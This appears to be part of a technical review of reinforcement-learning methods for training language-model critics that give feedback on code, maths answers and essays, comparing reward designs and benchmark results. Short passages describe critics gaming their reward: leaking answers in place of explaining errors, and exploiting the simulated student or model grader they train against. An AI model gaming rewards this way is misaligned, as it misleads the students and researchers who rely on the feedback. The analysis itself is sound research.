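The correction bonus really is different, because breaking a right answer costs only a fifth of what fixing a wrong one earns. As in contest programming, criticism pays only when the answer's chance $p$ of being right is low enough. With $f$ and $b'$ again for the chances that criticism fixes a wrong answer and breaks a right one, and $w$ for the reward for keeping a right answer, the condition becomes

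$$p < \frac{f}{f + w\,b'}$$

When $f$ and $b'$ are both 0.4, the critic should criticise an answer if its chance of being right is below 50 per cent with $w = 1$, or below 83 per cent with $w = 0.2$. About two-thirds of the editor's first answers on GSM8K are right, so an unsure critic does better to approve when $w = 1$ and to criticise when $w = 0.2$. Changing the reward moves this threshold but doesn't make the critic any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

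Revision rewards train a critic's judgement only indirectly, because its verdict affects the reward only through the editor. If the editor fixes 40 per cent of the wrong answers that the critic rejects, a correct rejection earns nothing six times out of ten, so the reward is a very noisy signal for learning to judge. Xi and colleagues suggest that revision rewards overlook discrimination. That is slightly too strong, since a critic that judged perfectly would earn more under any of the three.

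### Judgment first, then revision

Critique-RL teaches judgment directly. After SFT on 6,000 critiques, it has two stages of 500 training steps each:

1. The critic judges each step of a solution and then the final answer. It earns $J(c) = 1$ if its verdict on the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The editor doesn't run.
2. The editor revises after each critique. The critic now earns a revision reward as well, and the KL penalty measures its distance from the stage-one model:

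$$R(y') + \beta_1\, J(c) - \beta_2\, \text{KL}$$

Both stages use RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline for each sample is the average reward of the other samples, so it needs no value network.

The judgment reward in stage two changes the threshold for criticism to

$$p < \frac{f + \beta_1}{f + b' + 2\beta_1}$$

As $\beta_1$ grows, the threshold approaches one half, where an honest judge switches verdicts. With the revision reward alone, the threshold for the supervised critic in contest programming was about 6 per cent. Setting $\beta_1$ to 0.2 would raise it to 23 per cent, and a value of 0.9 would raise it to 38 per cent. The Critique-RL paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so it is hard to know how strongly training pushed the critic toward honest verdicts.

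### How much each reward contributed

The main experiments add MATH, a set of competition problems, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one revision, and the last column gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdicts on MATH.

| Critic | MATH (3B) | GSM8K (3B) | AQuA (3B) | MATH (7B) | GSM8K (7B) | AQuA (7B) | Verdicts, MATH (3B) |
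|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| SFT | 44.2 | 69.1 | 46.5 | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 66.5 |
| Repeated rejection sampling | 44.4 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 54.1 | 80.5 | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| PPO, revision reward | 44.5 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| GRPO, revision reward | 46.1 | 70.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 75.9 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 82.8 |

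Supervised fine-tuning did reasonably well on mathematics problems. Scores on MATH and GSM8K were 3 to 7 points higher with the supervised critics, and PPO with a revision reward did barely better than those critics on MATH. The supervised critics lowered the score on AQuA, but the percentages are consistent with a test of 254 questions, so the losses would be nine or ten questions. The tables also lack a run in which the editor tries again without a critique, so part of each gain over "None" may come from the second attempt.

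Critique-RL scored highest in all six columns, but its GSM8K score of 75.9 for the smaller model is probably slightly too high. Xi and colleagues moved two training coefficients by about 2 per cent in each direction and a third by 20 per cent, and all six of these settings scored between 74.2 and 74.7. Such small changes should hardly matter, so 74.5 is a safer estimate, which is still higher than every alternative's score.

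Removing one part of the method at a time shows where the gain came from, again with the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | MATH | Verdicts, MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 |
| Stage one only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 |
| Stage two only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 |
| No judgment reward or KL penalty in stage two | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Change reward in stage two | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 |
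| Correction bonus in stage two | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 |

A critic trained only to judge, with no reward from revisions, did about as well on MATH as one trained only on revisions with GRPO (45.9 against 46.1). Combining the two rewards from the start gave 47.6, and training on judgment first added another point. That gain may simply reflect more training, since a second round of both stages raised the score to 51.0.

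The change reward has the same expected gradient as the final-correctness reward, so the difference between their scores is a useful measure of noise. On AQuA, the change reward scored 2.8 points lower, a gap of seven questions. Chance is a better explanation for this gap than the one Xi and colleagues suggest, which is that the final-correctness reward matches the test score more closely. Maximising the change in correctness maximises that score too. Chance could equally explain most of the other differences in the AQuA column.

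Better verdicts explain only part of Critique-RL's advantage. Stage one raised verdict accuracy on MATH by 12 points but the accuracy of revised answers by less than two. Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an outside checker that identified the wrong answers, so the critics only had to give advice. The score on MATH rose to 48.4 per cent for the supervised critic and 53.3 per cent for Critique-RL. Critique-RL's lead was about as large as without the checker, so much of it must come from better advice on wrong answers. Learning to spot an error may also help a critic explain it.

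### New problems and other editors

Critique-RL also did best on two datasets that the critics had not trained on. On SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic word problems, the smaller editor scored 70.7 per cent alone, 74.7 with the supervised critic, 76.0 with the GRPO critic and 78.3 with Critique-RL. On TheoremQA, which contains university-level questions, the scores in the same order were 15.1, 15.3, 15.8 and 16.8. The ranking was the same for the larger model, which scored 89.7 on SVAMP and 21.4 on TheoremQA with Critique-RL.

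The verdicts did not transfer nearly as well when Xi and colleagues paired the 7-billion-parameter critic with a stronger editor, a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On TheoremQA, this editor's first answers were right 21.6 per cent of the time. The supervised critic's verdicts were correct 24.4 per cent of the time, little better than approving every answer. Critique-RL's verdicts were correct 51.1 per cent of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been correct 78 per cent of the time. Even so, the revised answers were right about equally often, 29.8 per cent of the time with the supervised critic and 30.4 per cent with Critique-RL.

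On the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition, both the supervised critic and the one trained with Critique-RL approved far too many answers. The supervised critic's verdicts were right 6.67 per cent of the time. Because 6.67 per cent of first answers were correct, a critic that approved all of them would have scored the same. Critique-RL raised verdict accuracy to 30.1 per cent and the accuracy of revised answers from 7.5 to 8.5 per cent.

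Another test compared Critique-RL with training the model that answers. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.8 per cent after reinforcement learning on its own answers, and 56.5 per cent after training to correct itself with the method of Kumar and colleagues. An editor with no such training scored 58.4 per cent when paired with a Critique-RL critic. The separate critic's lead over self-correction training is under two percentage points, but the critic can also be used with another editor, unlike self-correction training.

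### Good verdicts with poor advice

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse of the pilot's problem. Its supervised critics seemed to judge well, but their advice barely helped. The team fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 critiques of mathematics answers, keeping only critiques with correct verdicts. On the 2025 AIME, fine-tuning raised the verdict accuracy of the critic based on Qwen2.5 from 51.8 to 80.6 per cent. The editor scored 14.4 per cent alone and 15.0 per cent with that critic's critiques.

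Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, and pointed to errors without explaining how to fix them. One critic's accuracy of 80.6 per cent may also overstate its ability. If the tested answers had the usual mix, over 85 per cent were wrong, and a critic that rejected every answer would have scored higher. The other critic, based on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, was tested on a roughly even mix of right and wrong answers and reached 78.9 per cent, which it could not have done by giving every answer the same verdict. Its advice still raised the editor's score by only about two points, from 49.2.

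RefCritic's reward combines judgment and revision in one formula:

$$J(c) + \lambda\, \bar{R}, \qquad \bar{R} = \begin{cases} \text{share of 8 revisions that are correct} & \text{if the critic rejects a wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Averaging eight revisions removes much of the editor's luck from the reward. There is no term for breaking a right answer, because the editor revises only what the critic rejects, and a mistaken rejection already loses the judgment reward. To save computation, Tang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 for the first 600 steps and to 1 for another 300. They also ran the control that most studies lack, 900 steps with $\lambda = 0$ throughout. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 critic:

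| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Judgment reward, 600 steps | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Judgment reward, 900 steps | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Judgment for 600 steps, then both rewards for 300 | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

At equal length, the revision reward added between 1.3 and 2.1 points. The judgment reward alone produced about three-quarters or more of the total gain over SFT, without running the editor during training. For the critic based on the stronger reasoning model, the last 300 steps with both rewards added 1.2 points on the 2025 AIME and slightly lowered the other two scores. A developer with a limited budget and easily checked answers should therefore probably start with the judgment reward.

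The training also seems to have improved more than the critic's final verdict. After both stages, the reasoning-model critic scored 77.1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, compared with 68.8 for the untrained model, although nobody had labelled individual steps for its training. The verdicts are also useful without any editing. When the developer took 64 answers, discarded those the critic rejected and chose the most common of the rest, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 62.0 to 68.1 per cent. Outside mathematics, the same critic raised its editor's score from 51.0 to 54.1 per cent on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and from 58.7 to 59.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

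### Scoring the four transitions

Two studies from 2026 base the reward on whether the answer is right before and after feedback. In *ProCrit*, Xu, Wu and colleagues train a critic to help a model decide whether a post with a picture is sarcastic. The critic receives 1 if the revision fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 otherwise. They intend the zero to discourage generic feedback by rewarding only verified improvements.

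With only two possible answers, however, this reward is the same as the change-in-correctness reward from the Critique-RL pilot. It has the same expected gradient as rewarding final correctness, so withholding credit for unchanged answers can't by itself discourage anything. The critic also earns a judgment reward for rating right answers high in quality and wrong ones low. On the main benchmark of 2,409 posts, accuracy was 82.5 per cent without revision, 82.9 with the supervised critic and 84.0 after reinforcement learning. Removing either reward lowered F1 by less than a point, which is too little to show which matters more. On posts from Reddit, which was not in the training data, revision with the trained critic lowered accuracy from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent.

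*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that receives feedback instead of the one that gives it. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, receives a stock comment that challenges the answer, supports it or asks for a check, and then answers again. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. For a given first answer, only the difference between the two possible rewards matters. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1.1 more than staying wrong, while keeping a right answer earns 1.6 more than abandoning it, so the reward favours caution about changing answers.

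The levels would matter if the same reward also trained the first answer, because correcting a wrong first answer earns a higher reward than answering correctly both times. Xu, Zhou and colleagues put most of the weight on the second answer, which limits this incentive. First answers became slightly less accurate with their smaller model and slightly more accurate on average with the larger one, so there's no clear sign that either model learned to start with a wrong answer.

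For the larger model, which has 9 billion parameters, average accuracy after feedback was 45.4 per cent before training and 45.0 per cent after training with a reward for the final answer. Scoring the transitions raised it to 50.1 per cent. Adjusting the weights and concentrating training on the second answer raised it to 53.0 per cent. A separate module that determines the final answer brought it to 55.6 per cent, but the competing methods didn't have this module, so 53.0 per cent is the fairer figure for comparison.

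The rise from 45.0 to 50.1 is larger than one would expect from the algebra. Xu, Zhou and colleagues attribute it to a more varied reward, which gives training more to learn from. But part of that variation reflects only whether the first answer was right, which the response to feedback can't change. Their comparison with SFT is easier to interpret. As SFT taught the model to correct more wrong answers, the model also abandoned more right ones, and in the strongest version it abandoned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. Supervised critics in contest programming showed nearly the same pattern, although there the model being trained was the one writing the feedback.

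### Giving away the answer

Coffee-Gym's PPO critic sometimes put the repair code in its critique, and a mathematics critic can likewise write "The answer should be 42" for the editor to copy. If the editor copies reliably, this answer leakage earns more reward on average than a hint whenever the critic is more likely to solve the problem than the editor is to solve it with the hint.

Leakage does no harm if a user wants only correct answers, although it would then be simpler to ask the critic for its own answer. Leakage matters when a student should learn from the feedback, or when researchers want to measure how well a critic explains errors. It also matters when a weak critic advises a stronger editor, because a critic that can't solve a problem can help only if it has learned to find mistakes.

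The studies in this section deal with the problem very unevenly:

- Xi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assess 600 critiques that had turned wrong answers into right ones. It rated 93.3 per cent as high quality, but the assessment didn't separate critiques that explained the error from those that supplied the answer.
- Tang and colleagues used rules to remove critiques that risked revealing the solution from the SFT data, and their prompt includes "Do not expose any answer!" The reinforcement learning reward has no penalty for leaking, however, so training could bring the habit back.
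- In ProCrit, leakage is part of the task. When there are only two answers, telling the editor that its answer is wrong tells it the right one.
- ReCrit's stock comments contain no information about the problem, so any correction has to come from the model's own reasoning.

A stricter approach puts the rule into the reward. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutors with reinforcement learning and uses a judge model to reject any conversation in which the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or sets out the whole solution. The rule also covers hints phrased as questions, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as giving away the step. The judge votes three times and must quote the offending turn.

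Masking the answer takes less work. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) counts only explicit statements of the true answer as leakage, and deletes them before the editor reads the message. This would remove an answer stated as "42" but not a full derivation that stops one line before the answer. Withholding the answer from the critic also helps. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports that teacher models leaked less when they had seen neither the answer nor the solution. The Critique-RL and RefCritic critics see neither, so they have to solve a problem before they can leak its answer.

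Leaked answers can change a study's conclusions. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compared styles of feedback with and without the messages that revealed answers. The same style led to the most accurate revisions in both cases, but two of its five significant advantages over other styles were no longer significant without those messages.

Even with leaks banned, a vague or irrelevant critique can receive a reward, because the editor may succeed despite it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

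The best evidence against leakage in Critique-RL comes from a test with a much larger editor. The 7-billion-parameter critic advised Qwen2.5-72B, which solved 79.1 per cent of a 500-problem sample of MATH without advice, whereas a 7-billion-parameter editor solved 45.7 per cent of the full test. The critic could not have solved many problems that the larger editor missed. Its advice raised the score to 80.3 per cent, a gain of about six problems, compared with 79.2 per cent for the supervised critic.

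## Essays and open-ended answers: feedback where no test can score the revision

Unlike programs and mathematics problems, essays have no tests or answer key, so a reward based on the revision needs a model to grade the revised essay and, when the feedback is for students, another to simulate the student. In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a feedback model this way and called the method PROF. It mostly beat imitation with the simulated student used in training, but not with a different simulated student.

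### A simulated student and a model grader

The essays came from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Each student wrote a letter to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, arguing against either a tax or a ban on automation after a rise in the minimum wage. Three classmates reviewed each letter, and the student then revised it. Nair and colleagues collected 363 drafts with their reviews and revisions, and set aside 72 of them for testing.

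They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model, on the classmates' reviews to get a supervised critic. They fine-tuned another copy on the students' revisions, so that it would take a draft and a review and rewrite the draft as a student might. A round of PROF then goes like this:

1. The critic writes five reviews of each draft.
2. The simulated student revises the draft after each review.
3. GPT-4 grades the revisions with the course's own rubric.
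4. The reviews that led to the best and worst revisions form a DPO pair, and the critic trains on these pairs.

The updated critic writes the reviews for the next round, so the pairs don't become as outdated as in ordinary DPO. Nair and colleagues ran three rounds at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random the simulated student's writing is), producing nine critics.

They also built a simulated student from GPT-3.5 and used it only for testing, because a critic might learn to exploit a simulator it trains with. The table gives the revised essays' rubric scores out of 100, averaged over three test temperatures.

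| Source of the reviews | Simulator used in training (Llama) | New simulator (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, shown examples | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4, shown examples | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| Supervised critic | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| PROF, average of nine critics | 75.4 | 78.9 |
| PROF, best of nine critics | 76.3 | 80.0 |

Eight of the nine PROF critics beat the supervised one with the training simulator, but only two did with the new simulator, where the average PROF critic was half a point worse. Much of what the critics learned seems to have been specific to the simulated student used in training. Nair and colleagues emphasise the best scores, but choosing the best of nine critics on the test set overstates PROF's performance.

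GPT-4 also rated the reviews themselves on four teaching criteria. The supervised critic scored lowest, at 63.1, compared with 72.5 for GPT-4 and 72.4 for the best PROF critic, even though its reviews led to some of the best revisions. Nair and colleagues suspect that the supervised critic told students exactly what to change, which helps a revision but lowers the score on encouraging active learning.

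No student received PROF's reviews. The closest check compares the simulators' revisions with those real students made after classmates reviewed their essays. By one annotator's count, across ten essays, the real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the reviews and 1.4 that did not. The Llama simulator averaged 2.4 changes that followed the reviews and 1.3 that did not at the middle temperature, and 3.6 and 4.1 at the highest. The GPT-3.5 simulator never averaged more than 1.9 changes that followed the reviews.

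The critic adapted to these habits. When trained with the low-temperature simulator, which revised little, it learned to propose many more solutions and comment more on individual passages. Such feedback may help a student who is reluctant to revise but be too much for one who acts on most comments.

The grader is also imprecise. GPT-4's grades differed from the instructors' by a mean squared error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Nair and colleagues call reliable. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 29 points out of 100. Some of this error cancels when one compares averages over the same essays, but PROF's best result beats imitation by only 0.6 points.

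### Scoring the feedback and skipping the revision

A simpler approach is to reward feedback for meeting a rubric. Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for school mathematics. They used 1,418 multiple-choice questions with a teacher-written feedback message for each wrong answer. GPT-4 judged whether each message met five criteria: being correct, keeping the answer hidden, suggesting what to do next, naming the student's error and sounding encouraging. A correct message that meets $k$ of the five criteria scores $k/5$, and an incorrect message scores zero. For each wrong answer, they had one message from a teacher and three from language models, and they used DPO to train a model to prefer the higher-scoring message in each pair. They also added pairs that needed no judge, in which the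 worse message was one that a teacher had written for a different wrong answer.

| Source of the messages | Correct | Names the error | Suggests a next step | Encouraging | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 63% | 43% | 74% | 100% | 0.49 |
| SFT on teachers' messages | 65% | 68% | 49% | 19% | 0.49 |
| DPO on rubric scores | 70% | 82% | 95% | 66% | 0.65 |
| DPO with mismatched messages added | 77% | 86% | 95% | 57% | 0.71 |
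| Teachers | 91% | 82% | 67% | 41% | 0.73 |

Scarlatos and colleagues conclude that standard fine-tuning is not effective for feedback, since SFT scored no better overall than the untrained model. But SFT made the model much more likely to name the error, and cut the share of messages that gave away the answer from 37 to 2 per cent. Lower marks for tone offset these gains, because the model copied the teachers' brisk tone. The teachers, who had written their messages without knowing the rubric, also lost marks for this tone.

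More importantly, DPO raised the share of correct messages from 65 to 77 per cent. More than half of that rise came with the mismatched pairs. As with the correct-against-wrong pairs in Coffee-Gym, contrasting a right diagnosis with a plausible wrong one helped without any editor.

GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also graded the test, so the DPO critics may have learned its mistakes. On 80 messages, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 76 per cent of the time, but when it judged that a message named the student's error, the raters agreed only 56 per cent of the time. It tended to accept convincing explanations that required a calculation to check.

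Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, also reward the feedback itself, because revision rewards need a simulated writer and revision data that are not public. They fitted three small reward models to human ratings of 1,920 comments on short stories. The ratings covered whether a comment identifies the biggest problem, whether it is specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story. Human and model judges preferred feedback from the critic trained with GRPO on these rewards to feedback from strong baselines, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

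The reward models' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with a fresh set of human ratings, compared with 0.38 for a panel of language models acting as judges. Fitting a reward to human ratings therefore seems slightly better than prompting a judge. But raters who are asked whether a comment would improve the story still have to predict a revision, so the method replaces a simulated writer with a rater's guess about how a real writer would revise.

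### Did the critique cause the improvement?

Often the feedback's reader is a language model, so training doesn't need to simulate it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes a critic trained for a language model that edits creative writing and research reports. The critic and editor both start as Qwen3-8B. The reward, TAIScore, comes from gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, which reads the instruction, first response, critique and revision together. It rates whether the critique is valid, whether the editor followed it, whether the targeted weakness improved, and whether everything still fits the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which GRPO uses to compare four critiques of the same response.

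The researchers wanted the judge to see the editor's response because a critique can look good but be too ambitious. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one, the judge rated the critiques slightly higher, but the Qwen3-8B editor followed them less closely. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested a rival and a stronger mentor, and the editor largely made those changes. The larger critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, climax and ending, and the editor adopted scattered pieces of it.

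The main comparison uses WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks on which the editor's first responses averaged 72.33. Only the feedback to the editor varied.

| What the editor received | Score after revision | Difference from no critique |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | – |
| A generic critique | 73.34 | +0.04 |
| A TAIScore critique of some other response | 72.88 | −0.42 |
| A critique from gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 73.82 | +0.52 |
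| A critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 74.23 | +0.93 |
| A critic rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 | +1.14 |
| A critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | +1.81 |

The controls for the TAIScore critic are better than those in most studies of critics. A second attempt alone would have produced about a third of the critic's total gain. Shuffling the critiques among responses reduced the gain to below that level, so the benefit depends on each critique's specific comments about the response it was written for.

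TAIScore checks whether a critique caused an improvement only by having the judge read the texts. If a critique asks for a clearer ending and the editor improves the dialogue instead, the revision may be better, but the critique should receive little reward. A simpler reward, based only on how much the revision improved, would reward it in full. This is mostly a problem of noise, though the researchers present it as a failure of the simpler reward. As in RCO, when training compares critiques of the same response, improvements the editor would have made anyway cancel out on average, so with enough samples the simpler reward measures each critique's effect correctly. TAIScore can do this with fewer samples by discounting unrelated improvements, if the judge recognises them. It can also give too little reward to a critique that helps in a way the judge didn't connect to it.

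The rewards also used different scales. The reward for better revisions had only three values, for better, equal and worse. If three in four revisions beat the first response, roughly the rate for revisions without a critique in the RCO experiments, all four revisions would win in 32 per cent of groups. The critic would learn nothing from those groups because every critique would get the same reward. TAIScore could still give the four critiques different scores, so its lead of 0.67 points may come partly from its finer scale. Testing a ten-point reward for the revision alone would show how much. The comparison also has no critic trained by SFT, so it doesn't show whether training with any of these rewards works better than SFT.

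### Critics that go stale

The same researchers then used DPO to train the editor to prefer its revisions to its first responses, so that it would write the better version on the first attempt. The score for its first responses rose from 72.33 to 75.41 when the untrained gpt-oss critic guided the revisions, to 75.96 with the TAIScore critic, and to 76.72 with three rounds that alternated between training the critic and training the editor. Three students compared responses to 50 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the alternating method's response in 36 cases and the single-stage method's in 5.

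The researchers take this as evidence that a critic should adapt as its editor improves. But alternating training also gave the editor new DPO pairs from its current writing in every round, and repeated DPO often beats a single round even without a critic. A run with fresh pairs and a fixed critic would separate the two effects. Their test of whether a critic should be matched to its editor is clearer. With critics trained for two other editors, the Qwen3-8B editor reached only 74.62 and 75.08, less than it reached with the much larger untrained critic.

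In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks, run science experiments and search for answers. These tasks have official scores, so the results don't depend on a model judge. The agent makes an attempt, the critic writes eight critiques, the agent tries again after each, and both models learn from the scores. The table shows the results with Qwen3-4B.

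| Training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone (GRPO) | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Agent with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Agent and critic together | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

On the household and science tasks, the frozen critic was worse than no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, this was true only on the science tasks. The kind of advice that was useful also changed during training. On the shopping tasks, general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent of the critiques, while critiques that pinpointed an error rose from 13 to 42 per cent.

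The name "stale" may be misleading for the middle row, because the frozen critic appears to be the starting model, untrained as a critic. Its poor final results could mean that it was never good. The training curves are better evidence of staleness, because on the shopping tasks the agent with a frozen critic did well early and fell behind later. Saving a trained critic halfway through training and giving it to the final agent would test staleness directly.

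### Where imitation was enough

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained their critic only by imitation and used reinforcement learning on the editor. Both models started from Llama-3.3-70B. The team collected human feedback on about 82,000 model answers to general requests and had people edit about 14,000 answers based on such feedback.

After SFT, the editor returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear problems. Human editors keep most of an answer, so a model that copies it predicts most of the tokens correctly and gets a low loss. The researchers trained a reward model to score good edits above unchanged answers and edits that ignored the feedback, and reinforcement learning with this reward stopped the copying.

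The next table shows what each part contributed when the system revised answers from a strong 70-billion-parameter model. Arena Hard contains difficult requests, and AlpacaEval contains easier ones. Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| The same model's own feedback and edits | 84.6 | 64.6 |
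| SFT editor trained without feedback | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| SFT critic and SFT editor | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| SFT critic and RL editor | 87.0 | 62.8 |

Feedback from the model trained by imitation raised scores by about 2 points on difficult requests and lowered them by 3 on easy ones. Reinforcement learning stopped the copying, but its effect on the scores was small and mixed. The full system raised the Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8 when the first answers came from the weaker Llama-3.3-70B. Without a run that omits the feedback, we can't tell how much of this large gain came from the critic.

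Many of the supervised critic's critiques described an answer without suggesting any improvement, a weakness that a revision reward might have removed. The editor usually received three critiques, of which only about two were useful. To deal with this, Wang, Zeng and colleagues sampled more critiques and favoured those with words such as "however" and "lack". Giving the editor 16 useful critiques raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. With several drafts per request and a better model for choosing among the results, the system reached 92.7. Annotators preferred its answers in 16 cases and the original model's in 7, with 21 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eleven.

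Imitation looks even better in Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025), *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*. Students in a C programming course at the University of Auckland acted as tutors and explained the bugs in 30 short programs. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on about 1,900 of these explanations. With the same simple prompt, the share of correct feedback rose from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent for Llama3-8B and from 55.0 to 88.3 per cent for Phi3. Only 77.3 per cent of a sample of the students' own explanations were correct.

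The models could beat the students they imitated because, as the study describes it, they were tested on the same 30 programs they had trained on, with about 60 explanations for each. If most students find the bug, a model that has learned the most common explanation will be right more often than the average student. The models also received the corrected program, as the students had, so they weren't at a disadvantage from references written with hindsight. The study therefore shows that imitation can work well when a teacher needs feedback on a fixed set of exercises, but not how the models would do on new bugs or whether students could fix their programs with the help.

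The choice of reference feedback also matters. *FeedEval* (2026) presents a method for rating feedback on essays. A critic trained on feedback that the method rated highly led to larger gains in simulated revisions than one trained on poorly rated feedback. When GPT-5.1 rated the feedback instead, the advantage was inconsistent. Developers can thus improve a supervised critic by filtering its references, but selecting feedback only because it seems impressive may not help.

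### Which model to train

If the editor's weights are available, training the editor first is often better. On WritingBench, feedback from the TAIScore critic raised the score of the untrained editor's revisions to 75.11. Training the editor on revisions guided by an untrained critic raised the score of its first responses to 75.41, with no critique or revision needed at inference. In the *COFFEE* experiments on code, too, DPO on the editor alone matched DPO on the critic.

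HelpSteer3 suggests an easy check before training a critic: counting how often the editor returns the answer unchanged after clear, correct feedback. An editor that ignores a third of its feedback limits every critic, and its failures would also add noise to a revision reward. Training the critic makes more sense when the editor is a commercial model that the developer can't change, and it is the only option when the editor is a student.

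### Simulated readers and model judges

Students are also the readers that models simulate least reliably. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' predictions with 321 Japanese high-school students' ratings of feedback on biology questions. When the models had no examples of a student's other ratings, their predictions of individual ratings often had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the real ones. With six examples, the best model reached 0.48. The models were better at predicting the average rating for each type of feedback, with correlations up to 0.64, which GPT-5 reached with no information about the students.

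The models also overrated very detailed feedback and feedback full of symbols. This is more worrying for training than the low correlations, because a critic trained on a consistent preference for detail learns to write more detail. The models only rated the feedback and did not use it to revise anything, but PROF's weak results with a new simulator suggest that simulated revisions have similar problems.

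Replacing the judge is a useful but limited check. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the TAIScore revisions, it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 78 per cent of the pairs that both judges ranked. The reward was therefore not specific to one model, but two language models can share preferences that human readers don't have.

For essays, the direct test is to give students reviews from either the supervised critic or the PROF critic at random, and have instructors grade the revisions without knowing which critic each student had. If grades have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting PROF's best lead of 0.6 points with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 4,400 students in each group. Detecting a lead of 3 points, large enough for a teacher to care about, would take about 175 in each group. That is about 350 in total, roughly the number of students who wrote the 363 essays in PROF's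 dataset.
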